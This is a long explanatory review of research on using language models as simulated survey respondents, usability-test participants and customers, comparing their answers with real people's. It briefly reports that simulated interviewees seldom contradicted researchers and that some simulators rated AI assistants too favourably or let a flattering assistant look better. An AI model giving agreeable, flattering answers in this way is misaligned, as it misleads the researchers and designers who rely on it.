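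None of the four models beat the lookup table on either survey. This matters less for a team with a new product, which doesn't have the real answers to the same question that the table requires. The models also exaggerated differences between groups, which is a bigger problem. Political views explained about 1.5 percent of the variation in real people's confidence in banks, but up to 67 percent in the models' answers. Answers about whether the government should take more responsibility for providing for everyone differed by less than 5 points between real people with different levels of education, but by 74 points between the simulated groups.

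Critics have often complained that models make members of a social group too alike. Chen and colleagues present their result, that models exaggerate differences between groups, as the opposite, but both can happen when a model always gives the most likely answer for each group. Suppose that 45 percent of older users and 55 percent of younger ones understand the compass. The model would then have none of the older users understand it and all of the younger ones do so, which removes the differences within each group and widens the gap between the groups from 10 percentage points to 100. This probably isn't the whole explanation, because the models also exaggerated group differences when they gave a probability for each answer.

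Part of the exaggeration may come from the method. Chen and colleagues used the full surveys to calculate the human figures but only about 100 respondents per question for the models, and small samples make groups look more different than they are. With seven political groups and 100 respondents, politics would appear to explain about 6 percent of the variation even if the answers were unrelated to politics. On the US survey, the median excess was only 3 to 10 percentage points, depending on the model and prompt, so chance could account for much of it, but not for the results on banks or government responsibility.

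These problems may not show up in the overall result. When the models gave probabilities, their combined answers on the US survey were very close to people's, with a Jensen-Shannon divergence of 0.011 to 0.023. *Answering the persona, not the person* (2026) cites a market-research method, developed with Colgate-Palmolive, in which models describe their reaction to a product in words and a program converts the words into a rating. Across 57 surveys on personal-care products, the method's rankings of products by how likely people were to buy them reached about 90 percent of the reliability of people's own repeated answers. A team could reasonably use such a ranking to choose between toothpastes, but not to decide which age group to sell them to.

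### Digital twins of real people

A model given only someone's age, sex and education has little basis for simulating that person except stereotypes. Researchers have therefore built digital twins, which simulate particular people using much more information about them.

Peng, Gui and colleagues (2025), in *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors*, gave a model each person's answers to more than 500 questions about personality, reasoning, economic preferences and other subjects. They then invited the same people to take part in 19 new studies with 164 measured outcomes, and had the twins answer the same questions. They scored each answer by how close it came to the person's:

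accuracy = 1 − (distance between the two answers / length of the scale)

If a person answers 5 on a scale from 1 to 7 and the twin answers 6, the accuracy is 1 − 1/6, or 0.83. The twins' average accuracy was 0.748, compared with 0.629 for random answers, 0.734 for a model given no information about the person, and 0.746 for a model given only demographic details. The 500 answers helped more in predicting who would give higher or lower answers than others, but the average correlation was still only 0.20, compared with 0.145 for demographics alone. *Large Language Models as Digital Twins* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion about personality questionnaires, where a low average error often meant only that the model's answers were close to a typical person's.

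Park, Zou and colleagues (2024), in *AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion*, got better results. In the current version of the study, they interviewed 1,052 Americans for about two hours each, collected survey answers from them and had Claude Opus 5.5 simulate each person. The researchers withheld the answers that the model had to predict. The table shows how often it chose the same option as the person on questions from the US social survey:

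| Basis for the prediction | Same answer |
|---|---|
| Most common answer in the sample | 59.3% |
| Demographic details | 60.4% |
| Interview | 69.4% |
| Other survey answers | 69.3% |
| Interview and other survey answers | 72.8% |
| The person's own answers two weeks later | 79.5% |

The last row gives a realistic upper limit, since people don't always answer the same question the same way twice. The interview and survey answers closed about two thirds of the gap between the result from demographic details and that limit.

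The two studies' results probably differ partly because Park and colleagues' questions were closer to what the model had been told. They removed questions that overlapped substantially with the interviews, but the interviews still stated the answer to about one question in ten and gave some basis for inferring the answer to about four more in ten. Peng and colleagues' new studies covered topics ranging from privacy to luxury goods. Park and colleagues also used a newer model. When Park and colleagues had people play games for real money, the richer information didn't improve predictions of people's choices, and the simulated players remained too rational.

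Using an unfamiliar app is also a behavior, and the interview asked people about their lives and opinions, not about icons. A newcomer with two hours for an interview could instead spend twenty minutes using the app. Park and colleagues recommend their method mainly when a company or researcher will reuse the same simulated people for many questions.

### Why a thousand runs are not a thousand people

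Usability tests often involve only about five participants. The chance that a problem shows up at least once is

chance = 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

where p is the share of users the problem affects and n is the number of participants. For a problem that affects 10 percent of users, each participant has a 0.9 chance of avoiding it. All five avoid it with a probability of 0.9⁵, or 0.59, so the test reveals it with a probability of 0.41. With 22 participants, the probability rises to 0.90.

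The formula assumes that each participant is an independent draw from the population. When one model simulates all the participants, p becomes the share of runs in which the model makes the error. If it always recognises the compass, p is zero, and the chance of finding the problem is 1 − 1ⁿ = 0 however many runs the team does. A test of a thousand real newcomers with no failures would be good evidence that the problem affects fewer than about 0.3 percent of users, but the same result from a thousand simulated newcomers would show only that this model, with these prompts, doesn't have the problem.

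Giving each run a different persona doesn't guarantee that any run will make the error. *Can LLM-Simulated Respondents Pre-Test Survey Questions?* (Bafna, MacComas and colleagues, 2026) simulated 1,271 residents of the Baltimore area, each based on a different real person's profile and answers to 258 questions. When asked how often they cycled, all 1,271 answered "Never".

Repeating the same prompt adds even less. When Chen and colleagues ran each US question twice for the same simulated person, Sonnet 4.6 changed 1.1 percent of its answers and the smaller Haiku 4.5 changed 2.6 percent. Reversing the order of the answer options changed about 10 percent of answers for both models. A team that repeats one prompt a thousand times will therefore get very consistent results, but some of them will depend on arbitrary choices in the prompt, such as the order of the options.

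A similar limit applies to averages. If a simulation is off by a fixed amount, called its bias, the expected squared error of its average is

error² = bias² + σ²/n

where σ is the standard deviation of individual answers. More runs shrink only the second term. Peng and colleagues' twins missed the human average by a typical 0.352 standard deviations, so their squared error was about 0.12σ². A random sample of eight people has the same expected squared error, since 1/8 is about 0.12. Peng and colleagues round this to ten people, although they simulated hundreds in a typical study.

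Extra runs are still useful when the model makes an error occasionally, because they raise the chance of seeing it. But the error's frequency in the runs doesn't measure how common it is among real users. A problem that appears in 300 of 1,000 simulated sessions may affect 3 percent of real users or 60 percent.

### Pretesting survey questions

People can misunderstand survey questions, so researchers test new ones before using them. In a cognitive interview, a participant answers a question and then explains how she understood it and arrived at her answer. If "How often do you use the app?" leads some people to count notifications they only glanced at, the interview can reveal it. A cognitive interview is therefore a comprehension test, and a model is likely to understand a question that confuses real respondents.

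Adhikari, Weber and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring LLMs for Automated Generation and Adaptation of Questionnaires*, automated these interviews. One model asks the questions and follows up on the answers, several others play respondents, and another reads the transcripts and suggests changes. In a repeat of a 2016 pretest by GESIS, a German social science institute, the system flagged five of 13 questions. That count doesn't show whether those five were the ones that had confused people.

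One published suggestion gives some reason for doubt. After a simulated respondent had trouble with the statement that the US Congress "acts in the best interests of the citizens", the system proposed saying that Congress "consistently prioritizes citizens' best interests over political agendas". This adds a comparison, and someone who thinks Congress both serves citizens and pursues political agendas may find the new version harder to answer.

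Adhikari and colleagues had 238 Americans rate model-written questions about political trust. The raters found the questions less clear but more specific after the simulated pretest. A separate group of 118 South Africans found a climate survey slightly clearer and less biased after the system adapted it for their country. All the raters had degrees in relevant subjects, so they poorly represented respondents who might struggle with the wording.

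The study by Bafna and colleagues is more rigorous but addresses a different part of pretesting, choosing which questions are worth asking. A questionnaire has limited space, and a question that everyone answers the same way wastes some of it. GPT-4.1 played simulated Baltimore residents and answered 22 questions planned for the area's 2026 survey. Bafna and colleagues registered the predictions and the planned analysis before the survey began, so the model couldn't have seen the results. The survey then collected answers from 1,161 real residents.

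The researchers ranked the questions in several ways, such as by average answer or by how much two groups differed, and compared each simulated ranking with the real one. They also split the real residents into two random halves and compared the halves' rankings.

| Questions ranked by | Simulated and real residents | Two halves of the real residents |
|---|---|---|
| Average answer | 0.71 | 0.98 |
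| Variation in answers | 0.31 | 0.92 |
| Difference between city and county residents | 0.88 | 0.88 |
| Difference between Black and White residents | 0.68 | 0.87 |
| Difference between full-time employed and unemployed | 0.57 | 0.55 |
| Difference between conservatives and liberals | 0.08 | 0.35 |

The model predicted the differences between city and county residents well and average answers reasonably well. Two statistical methods based on the previous year's answers had correlations of only 0.22 and 0.19 for average answers. Ten of the 22 questions had appeared in the 2024 survey, but leaving them out raised the model's correlation for average answers to 0.80. The exact figures are uncertain because there were so few questions, and the 95 percent interval for the 0.71 correlation runs from 0.34 to 0.90.

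The simulation was much worse at predicting the answers themselves. In it, 85 percent of residents said they walked somewhere a few times a week, but only 16 percent of real residents gave that answer. The distributions of simulated and real answers differed significantly on 20 of the 22 questions. The model also did poorly at ranking questions by how much people's answers varied, which researchers need to know to drop questions that everyone answers alike.

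Bafna and colleagues say they didn't test whether simulated respondents can reveal comprehension problems, but one of their additional results suggests this would be difficult. The model predicted that 4 percent of residents would know nothing about Homeland, a Baltimore neighbourhood, but 56 percent of real residents said they knew nothing about it. This gap is far larger than the gap of a third of a point in the paired-item ratings. A survey team relying on the simulation would have seen no need to explain where Homeland is.

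Kim, Jeong and colleagues (2024), in *LLM-Mirror*, use "pre-testing" in another sense, for checking in advance whether survey answers will support a theory. They gave GPT-4o some of each real respondent's answers and had it predict the rest. When they gave it bank customers' opinions of the bank's competence and likeability, satisfaction predicted loyalty much more strongly in its answers than in the customers' own, with a coefficient of about 0.7 to 0.8 compared with 0.22. The method also requires real answers from the people it simulates, so researchers have to run most of the survey before they can pretest it.

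### Comparing two designs

*The Illusion of Intervention* (Lin, Yun and colleagues, 2026) argues that testing two designs on the same simulated users often won't cancel out the model's biases, because the simulated users may change from one design to the other. A team that distrusts simulated percentages may therefore be unable to rely on simulated comparisons either.

In an experiment with real people, the researcher assigns participants to designs at random, so the two groups have similar experience, patience and eyesight. A persona prompt leaves most of these traits unstated, and the model infers them from the rest of its input, including the design. In its training text, people who use screens full of charts and technical terms tend to be experienced. A model given such a screen may therefore start to simulate a more experienced user, even though the persona hasn't changed. Lin and colleagues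 call this user drift.

Here is a hypothetical case in which neither design is easier for anyone:

| | Plain design | Technical design |
|---|---|---|
| Runs in which the model plays a novice | 80% | 40% |
| Novices who finish the task | 50% | 50% |
| Experienced users who finish the task | 90% | 90% |
| All simulated users who finish the task | 58% | 74% |

The technical design appears to win by 16 points only because the model simulated more experienced users for that design. More runs would not correct this error and would make the team more confident in the wrong answer.

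*The Challenge of Using LLMs to Simulate Human Behavior* (Gui and Toubia, 2023) had already reported signs of such confounding in simulated economic experiments. To detect it, Lin and colleagues propose asking the simulated user, after it has seen one version, about something the version couldn't have changed in a real person, such as race or citizenship. If the answers differ between versions, the model has been simulating a different person for each version.

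They tried this on six models. In one experiment, simulated users described only by age and sex discussed a book with a chatbot that was biased for or against it, then said how likely they were to read it. Lin and colleagues measured how far the answers about fixed traits differed between the two versions:

distance = ½ × Σ |share in version A − share in version B|

The sum runs over the possible answers, and the distance is 0 when the shares are identical and 1 when the two versions have no answers in common. The researchers found substantial distances for most models, though two of the weaker ones showed little drift in a similar experiment with films. A small distance by itself isn't evidence of a real difference, because with 30 runs per version, as in most of these experiments, chance alone would produce an average distance of about 0.10 for a trait that half the users have.

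Lin and colleagues then reduced the drift by adding the simulated users' own answers to the persona, so that both versions began with the same stated traits. Questions closely related to the experiment usually helped. General details such as income and education sometimes made the drift worse at first, which is a problem because most persona prompts consist of such details. The measured effect of the chatbot's bias also changed over the first few rounds and then settled, which suggests that drift had distorted it. No real people took part, so the study doesn't show that the final figures were right.

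A team comparing two versions of the language app could state in the persona how many similar apps the newcomer has used and how often she has seen a compass icon. It could then ask simulated users of both versions about related traits that the persona leaves open, such as their confidence with technology. If the answers differed between versions, the team would have a clear reason not to trust the comparison, though matching answers wouldn't prove that the model was playing equally inexperienced users.

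Adding personas can even reverse the result. In *Probe What-If Worlds Before You Ship*, Zhu, Hou and colleagues (2026) had simulated clients consider two revisions of a business contract. Acceptance of the more extensive revision was 17.25 points higher than acceptance of the other when the clients had detailed personas, but 15.5 points lower when they had none. Zhu and colleagues note that the prompts also differed in other ways, so the personas may not be the only cause. The choice of model had a large effect in *UserProxyBench* (2026), which had different models play the customers of one AI assistant. The assistant's average score ranged from 0.644 to 0.796 depending on the model.

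Simulated experiments also tend to exaggerate the differences they find. Park and colleagues ran five published experiments with both real and simulated participants. Simulations based on demographic details overestimated the effects by a median factor of 8.2, and simulations based on interviews and survey answers overestimated them by a median factor of 4.9. Both distinguished large effects from small ones well, though five experiments are too few to rely on. In one experiment with no detectable effect on people, the demographic simulations produced a statistically significant one. A design team relying on such a result would choose one version over another when a test with real users would have found no detectable difference.

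## Replacing real participants and what it risks

A simulated test with these faults may still look attractive when the alternative is no test. According to Prolific's *What 40 real shoppers and their AI doubles revealed*, teams building AI agents can ship five to ten new features a day, while a full evaluation with recruited participants takes two to three months. Prolific sells access to human participants, so it is admitting a weakness in its own product. A usability test with five people is much quicker, but no team can run one for every feature.

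### The case for simulated participants

Agnew, Bergman and colleagues (2024), in *The Illusion of Artificial Inclusion*, reviewed 13 papers and three commercial products that proposed replacing human participants with models. Of these 16 proposals, 14 promised greater speed or scale, eight promised lower costs, eight promised more diverse data and six promised to protect participants from harm. One paper estimated that a model labels text for about a thirtieth of what crowd workers cost. Two companies, Synthetic Users and OpinioAI, suggest that customers can simulate almost any community they can describe, and Synthetic Users' website advises researchers to "simulate to accelerate".

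The speed of simulated users helps most before a design is ready for real participants. If a button in a prototype doesn't work, a participant loses an hour and the team learns only that the button is broken. A simulated novice can find the same fault overnight and test the button again after each attempted repair. This also spares people who are hard to recruit, such as patients or older adults, from taking part in a badly planned study.

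Some researchers who distrust simulation accept such uses. Kapania, Agnew and colleagues (2024) interviewed 19 qualitative researchers for *'Simulacrum of Stories'*. Most thought a model could at best help them try out interview questions when they couldn't find people for a pilot. One also thought it could be useful to simulate members of hate groups, whom she didn't feel safe interviewing.

Two other claims by companies need more care. Synthetic Users argues against building digital twins of particular people, because twins need sensitive data and go out of date, and says it instead models "the space of likely behaviors rather than individuals". This addresses a real privacy concern, but it also means customers have no individual whose answers they can compare with the simulation's. Forrester's *Power Growth With Synthetic Data* repeats a claim by the survey company Qualtrics that simulated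 respondents are far less susceptible than people to priming, in which something seen earlier influences a later answer. Forrester treats this as a possible gain in accuracy, but it is a defect when the goal is to predict how real customers will respond, because they will be primed.

Researchers have been slow to adopt the method. User Interviews' *The State of Synthetic Users* surveyed 150 researchers. According to a re-tabulation by the blog Development Corporate, 97 percent had used AI tools in their research, but 28 percent had never used simulated participants and chose not to, and another 25 percent hadn't considered them. User Interviews is a business that recruits human participants, and its respondents may also favor them.

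### When the simulated user agrees with the designer

When a simulated user finds the intended path, the design appears to work, but the team can't tell from the result whether real newcomers would get lost. A simulated interview can mislead a researcher in the same way.

In a study by Kapania and colleagues, researchers each brought a transcript from a recent project and tried to recreate the interview with GPT-4 Turbo. Many were surprised at first by how well the answers matched. In one case, the model produced complaints about the lack of control over daily routines in care homes, much like those of the older people originally interviewed. But after several questions, the researchers noticed that the model's answers hardly ever contradicted them. One researcher had assumed that ride-hailing apps gave drivers little information about their own work, until some drivers told her they got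 all the information they needed. She found that the model's answers were instead fitted to her questions.

Nielsen Norman Group, a user-research consultancy, found a similar tendency when it compared real people with simulated ones from Synthetic Users and ChatGPT. Radical Product recounts that a simulated learner said it had completed all its online courses and enjoyed the discussion forums, while real learners often dropped out and found the forums contrived. The group's *Synthetic Users* advises that simulation may have a few uses but "user research needs real users". Radical Product also notes that the group earns its money from user research, though this doesn't explain why real learners often dropped out when the simulated one said it had finished every course.

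A defender of simulation can reply that a team should look into the places where a simulated newcomer gets stuck and conclude nothing from her successes. This rule is sound, but it means the team still has to test with people before it can say that the design works, so it loses the main saving that the companies advertise.

### Problems that no user has

A team that acts on the failures a model reports will also act on some false ones. Nearly half of SimUser's feedback didn't match anything a participant had said, and about a third of the problems GPT-4 reported in the heuristic evaluation weren't real. Each false report wastes someone's time, and some lead to changes that make a design worse.

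*This human study did not involve human subjects* (Hullman, Broska and colleagues, 2026) cites a replication of 156 published experiments in which models reproduced the direction and significance of up to 81 percent of the main effects. The models also produced significant results for up to 83 percent of the effects that had not been significant in people. Suppose a team uses a model to screen 100 ideas for improving its app, of which 20 would work, and that both figures apply. The model approves about 16 of the 20 good ideas and about 66 of the 80 others. About 20 percent of the 82 approved ideas are good, the same share the team would expect from choosing at random.

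Both figures are the highest that any model reached, and an effect that wasn't significant in people may still exist, so the problem is probably less severe than these figures make it look. Simulated results may also rank ideas usefully even when the significance tests are worthless. Hullman and colleagues accept that use, but warn that such a ranking is less precise than it looks. They suggest that research groups publish their simulated rankings alongside the eventual human results, so that others can learn how precise the simulated rankings are.

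A false alarm matters more when acting on it takes more work or could make the product worse for real users. Adding a text label to the compass takes minutes and is unlikely to hurt anyone who already understood it. Rebuilding the navigation because a simulated retiree described it as tiring takes much longer and could confuse people who had no trouble with the original.

### Who loses their say

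Agnew and colleagues argue that replacing participants would be wrong even if the models were accurate, partly because participants would lose power. A participant can refuse a question, withdraw her data, object to a study's aim, or report the study to a regulator, and a model does none of this for her. The developer who writes the persona prompt also decides what the simulated person cares about.

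Agnew and colleagues also question whether researchers can interpret a model's responses as they would a person's. When a participant clicks 2 on a seven-point scale, the researcher assumes that he would mean something similar by it if he were the participant. In their example, an alien wanders into the laboratory, nudges the mouse and happens to register a 2. The researcher has no grounds for counting this as a preference, because he doesn't know whether the alien has any. They grant that a model trained on human writing is less foreign than the alien, but doubt that a researcher can put himself in its place.

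This second argument is a stronger objection to using a model's explanations than to using its forecasts. If a simulation reliably predicted which icons newcomers would miss, a designer could rely on it without knowing what the model meant. The argument about power is also weaker for an ordinary usability test than for the public planning projects from which Agnew and colleagues take their ideal of participation, because the designer of a usability test already sets the tasks and decides what to change. Still, participants can raise problems nobody asked about, as when someone with a tremor mentions that the icons are too close together.

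Replacing real participants is riskiest for people with low literacy, disabilities or little digital experience, because designers know least about them and so can't easily tell when a simulation is wrong. One researcher in Kapania and colleagues' study simulated a low-income Latina student from Texas who had just been admitted to an elite university, and then an admitted student with no further description. The second student had family support and plenty of resources, while the Latina student's answers focused on what her community lacked and overlooked its strengths. The model's answers were also long, averaging 356 words across all the personas. A designer who reads fluent paragraphs from a simulated person with low literacy is unlikely to notice what a real one would struggle to express.

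Replacing participants with a model also raises a problem of consent. One researcher recalled a gig worker who clearly knew more about people renting out their accounts but didn't want to discuss it, and the researcher respected that. A model would not show this reluctance, and its answers may draw on experiences that people described online without agreeing to become interview material.

Human studies exclude people too. One of the same researchers observed that recruiting through social media misses people with little online presence, much as a model's training data does. A company that tests only on students also leaves out older users, and simulating them might at least remind the company to consider them. But it could also make the company feel that it has already accounted for them. The study has limits, since 16 of the 19 researchers were academics, they used a single model from 2024,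 and simulation threatens their work.

*NeuroDivSim* (Beckefeld and Detjen, 2026) offers designers some of the benefit of simulation without using a language model to stand in for users. The tool is meant to help designers think about users with attention or reading difficulties. A language model turns a description of a situation, such as booking a hotel on a laptop in a noisy office, into a list of steps and scores from 0 to 100 for things like text volume, visual clutter and time pressure. The designer checks and corrects these scores. Fixed rules, rather than the language model, then calculate how attention, fatigue and the risk of errors change from step to step.

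The designer can then change only the assumptions about the user. In the hotel example, the booking takes 373 seconds with the general settings, 389 with settings informed by research on dyslexia and 399 with settings informed by research on ADHD. Because the situation stays the same, the user drift that Lin and colleagues describe can't occur. The designer can also trace each recommendation, such as making the next action clearer, to the step and the assumption behind it.

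Beckefeld and Detjen chose the numerical settings themselves and say that the results don't predict what people with ADHD or dyslexia would do. But a hurried designer may still read a figure like 399 seconds as a prediction. They have tried the tool with ten prospective users to see how people work with it, but that trial didn't test whether the tool's warnings are right.

### Testing AI assistants with simulated users

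Developers testing an AI assistant need someone to talk to it each time it changes, and simulated users have become standard for this. In τ-bench, a widely used test, a model plays a customer who wants to change an order or return a product. The assistant succeeds only if the shop's database ends up in the right state and the customer has received all the required information.

Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues (2026), in *Lost in Simulation*, used GPT-4o as the assistant throughout and changed only the model that played the customer. The assistant succeeded in 67.0 percent of the shop tasks with Claude Sonnet 3.7 as the customer, 67.8 percent with GPT-4o, 71.3 percent with Kimi K2 Thinking and 75.9 percent with Claude Sonnet 4.5. Two equally good assistants could therefore appear to differ by nearly 9 points if they were tested with different simulated customers.

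They then had people in the United States, India, Kenya and Nigeria play the customer in 18 of the tasks. They had picked three tasks from each of six levels of difficulty, based on how often the assistant succeeded in five earlier runs with a simulated customer, from never to always. They measured how far the two kinds of customer differed:

gap = Σ w × |success with people − success with simulated customers|

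The sum runs over the six levels, and w is the share of the human attempts made at each level. For the American participants, the gap was 15.1 percentage points. The overall success rates were much closer. Across the six levels, the assistant succeeded 50 percent of the time with simulated customers, by design, and 45.2 percent of the time with the Americans. But on tasks where it had always failed with simulated customers, it succeeded 30.8 percent of the time with people, and on tasks where it had succeeded 60 percent of the time, it succeeded only 39.0 percent of the time with people.

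Some of the gap comes from the way the tasks were sorted. An assistant that completes a task 20 percent of the time has about a one in three chance of failing five runs in a row, and it would then seem to improve with any new set of customers, human or simulated. The sorting can't explain why the gap differed between groups who did the same tasks. For White speakers of Standard American English, the assistant succeeded 50.6 percent of the time and the gap was 11.7 points. For Black speakers of African American Vernacular English, it succeeded 39.4 percent of the time and the gap was 20.3 points. Among people aged 55 and over, the two success rates were 52.1 and 33.4 percent, though the second figure comes from only 22 people. A developer relying on the simulated results would have had a fair idea of how well the assistant served the first group but would have greatly overestimated how well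 it served the second.

The conversations also failed for different reasons. Seshadri and colleagues read 45 failed conversations with simulated customers and 45 with people. They blamed the assistant alone for 49 percent of the failures with simulated customers, but only 24 percent of those with people. In 62 percent of the failures with people, they blamed the customer alone, often because of a misunderstanding or because the person had passed on only part of the request. A developer who relies on simulated customers will see fewer of these failures, which novices are likely to have. The people were also playing a role, working from written instructions with no order of their own to change, so real customers might differ further.

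*Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (2026) reports similar results from a larger comparison of 31 simulators with 451 people on all 165 τ-bench tasks. The simulators were more uniform and more cooperative than the people, gave more information at the start, pushed back less when a conversation went badly and often rated the assistant more favourably.

Whether users push back matters because assistants make mistakes that a novice may not notice. Huang (2026), in *Do Simulated Users Push Back Like Real Users?*, took real conversations in which ChatGPT had clearly challenged or endorsed a user's belief. Several models then wrote the user's next message, and another model judged whether each real or simulated message disputed what the assistant had said.

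| | Pushed back after a challenge | Pushed back after an endorsement |
|---|---|---|
| Real users | 20.5% | 8.2% |
| GPT-6 Luna | 27.1% | 27.1% |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 33.8% | 25.6% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 50.0% | 33.0% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 43.4% | 23.6% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 13.5% | 7.1% |

The Claude models did this for only 200 of the roughly 1,800 conversations. Real users pushed back 12 points more often when the assistant disagreed with them, but Luna, the study's main simulator, showed no such difference. Most of the other simulators did, but they argued far too much.

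Luna seemed to react to whether the assistant was right. It disputed 49 percent of the assistant's challenges that a judging model considered wrong and 21 percent of those the judging model considered right. For endorsements, the figures were 58 and 16 percent. Among real users, the gap between wrong and right was only about 5 points in each case. One user argued that, seen from outside, nothing ever falls into a black hole. After the assistant agreed, the real user repeated the argument, while Luna, playing that user, explained why it was mistaken.

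This looks like knowledge leakage, and it would make an assistant that tells people what they want to hear look better than it is. A simulated user like Luna would catch many of the assistant's errors, and the developer would conclude that real users can catch them too. Telling Luna to use only knowledge the user had already shown helped somewhat. Luna corrected its own character less often but still disputed incorrect challenges.

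Models did all the labelling in this study. When Huang had two other models judge the messages, one found almost no difference between Luna and real users. The finding that most simulators push back too much seems to contradict the τ-bench comparison, where they pushed back too little. The most likely reason is that a τ-bench customer has a task to finish, while a ChatGPT user may simply be arguing. A developer would have to measure pushback for each simulator and each kind of conversation.

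### Correcting simulated answers with real ones

A team doesn't have to choose between simulated and real participants. It can test a small number of people, simulate those same people as well as many others, and use the first group to correct the results for the second. Hullman and colleagues describe several ways to do this. The best known, prediction-powered inference, estimates an average as follows:

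estimate = A − λ × (B − C)

A is the average answer of the people tested, B is the average answer of their simulated counterparts, and C is the average answer of all the other simulated people. The team chooses λ to make the estimate as precise as possible.

Suppose 100 newcomers rate how easy the language app is on a scale from 1 to 7, and their average is 4.2. Their simulated counterparts average 5.6, and 10,000 other simulated newcomers average 5.4. If λ is 0.5, the estimate is 4.2 − 0.5 × (5.6 − 5.4) = 4.1. The simulated ratings are far too high, but the error cancels out because it is in both simulated averages. The gap between those averages hints that the 100 people happened to be slightly easier to please than newcomers in general, so the estimate moves down a little.

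How much this helps depends on r, the correlation between people's answers and those of their counterparts. With far more simulated answers than real ones and the best choice of λ, the number of people needed for a given precision falls from n to about

n × (1 − r²)

Here r² is the share of the variation between people that the simulation predicts, so testing real people only has to average out the rest. At r = 0.3, 91 people plus the simulation give an estimate as precise as 100 people alone. At 0.5 the number needed falls to 75, and at 0.8 to 36. The digital twins that Peng and colleagues built had an average correlation of 0.20, which would reduce the number from 100 to 96.

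A simpler correction sets λ to 1, subtracting the simulation's whole average error. If real and simulated answers vary equally, the resulting estimate is less precise than one based on the people alone whenever r is below 0.5. At r = 0.3, a team would need 140 people with this correction to match the precision of 100 people without any simulation.

The saving also depends on several assumptions:

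- The people tested are a random sample of those the result is about, and the simulated people have the same mix of characteristics, or the team can reweight them so that they do.
- Nobody used the answers of the people tested to train or adjust the simulation.
- The correlation is between individuals answering this particular question. The 0.71 in the Baltimore survey compared average answers across questions, so it can't go into the formula.
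- The team has tested enough people to estimate λ and r reliably.

In the first-click study, nearly all of GPT-4.1's simulated newcomers clicked the same element. If all simulated newcomers do this, their clicks have zero correlation with those of real people, so they don't reduce the number of real participants needed.

In practice the savings have been small. In one study that Hullman and colleagues cite, researchers added 100,000 simulated decisions about moral dilemmas to 10,000 human ones. The combined data were at most as precise as 11,275 human decisions, a gain the formula would give for a correlation of about 0.35. Hullman and colleagues also ask whether a team that has tested enough people to measure the simulation's errors would still need the simulation. They think the method makes most sense where precision is valuable and people are expensive, as in trials of health programmes.

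Wang, Hunt and colleagues (2026), in *When Can LLM Digital Twins Reduce Human Measurement?*, explain why lifelike simulations can be useless for reducing the number of real answers a study needs. Randomly shuffling the twins' answers among the people they represent would preserve the average and the spread but remove the correlation with those people's real answers. A twin that always answers two points too high looks unrealistic but would be a perfect aid, because researchers could subtract the error. In reconstructions of 12 behavioural studies, twins could match the average effects while giving little information about which people departed from them. Newer models and richer descriptions didn't reliably reduce the need for real answers any further, and with only a few real answers to calibrate on, precision often failed to improve.

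In usability testing, teams also still need real people to find failure points that nobody expected. The method can make an estimate of how many newcomers miss the compass more precise, but only if the team already knows to measure that.

### What a claim of substitution has to show

Kutzner, Kacperski and colleagues (2026), in *Consequential Behaviour and Representational Fairness in the Validation of Synthetic Research*, distinguish between using simulated people to generate ideas, to stand in for a human sample in a comparison, and to forecast what people will do. They complain that evidence for idea generation is often used to support forecasting. Four of the seven authors work at Artificial Societies, which sells simulated populations, so the demands they make apply to their own company's product.

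Above all, Kutzner and colleagues want anyone who claims to forecast behaviour to check the forecast against what people actually do, since people often don't do what they say in a survey. They also want separate checks of the average, the spread of answers, the relations between answers and the reaction to changes in wording or order. The simulation should match people's inconsistency as well. In one study they cite, the correlation between satisfaction with life in general and with one part of it was 0.32 or 0.67, depending on which question came first, so simulated answers that don't change with question order fail the check even if they seem sensible.

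They want all of this reported for each group that matters, because a good overall figure can hide poor results for one group. A simulation that is correct for 90 percent of users could be correct for every younger user and wrong for half of the older ones, if older people make up a fifth of the total. Uneven errors also distort comparisons. Hullman and colleagues cite a demonstration in which labels that were 90 percent accurate biased an estimate by about 30 percent, and the 95 percent confidence intervals contained the true value only about 40 percent of the time.

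Before it stopped testing the language app with newcomers, a team would have to decide which result the simulation would replace, such as the list of failure points, and how many misses and false alarms it would accept. It would then stop changing the model and prompts, and test simulated and real newcomers on several designs that it hadn't used to adjust either. These should include a design with a known failure point and a version with that point repaired, since a simulation that fails there in both versions is of no use. The team would also test a second group of real newcomers to see how much results vary between human groups, because the simulation shouldn't have to match real newcomers more closely than the two groups match each other. Older and less experienced newcomers would need separate groups, large enough to reveal a difference.

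If the simulation passed, the team would have evidence about only one version of one model on one kind of app. The team would have to test with people again when the model's developer replaced that version, or when the team switched from testing language lessons to testing loan agreements.
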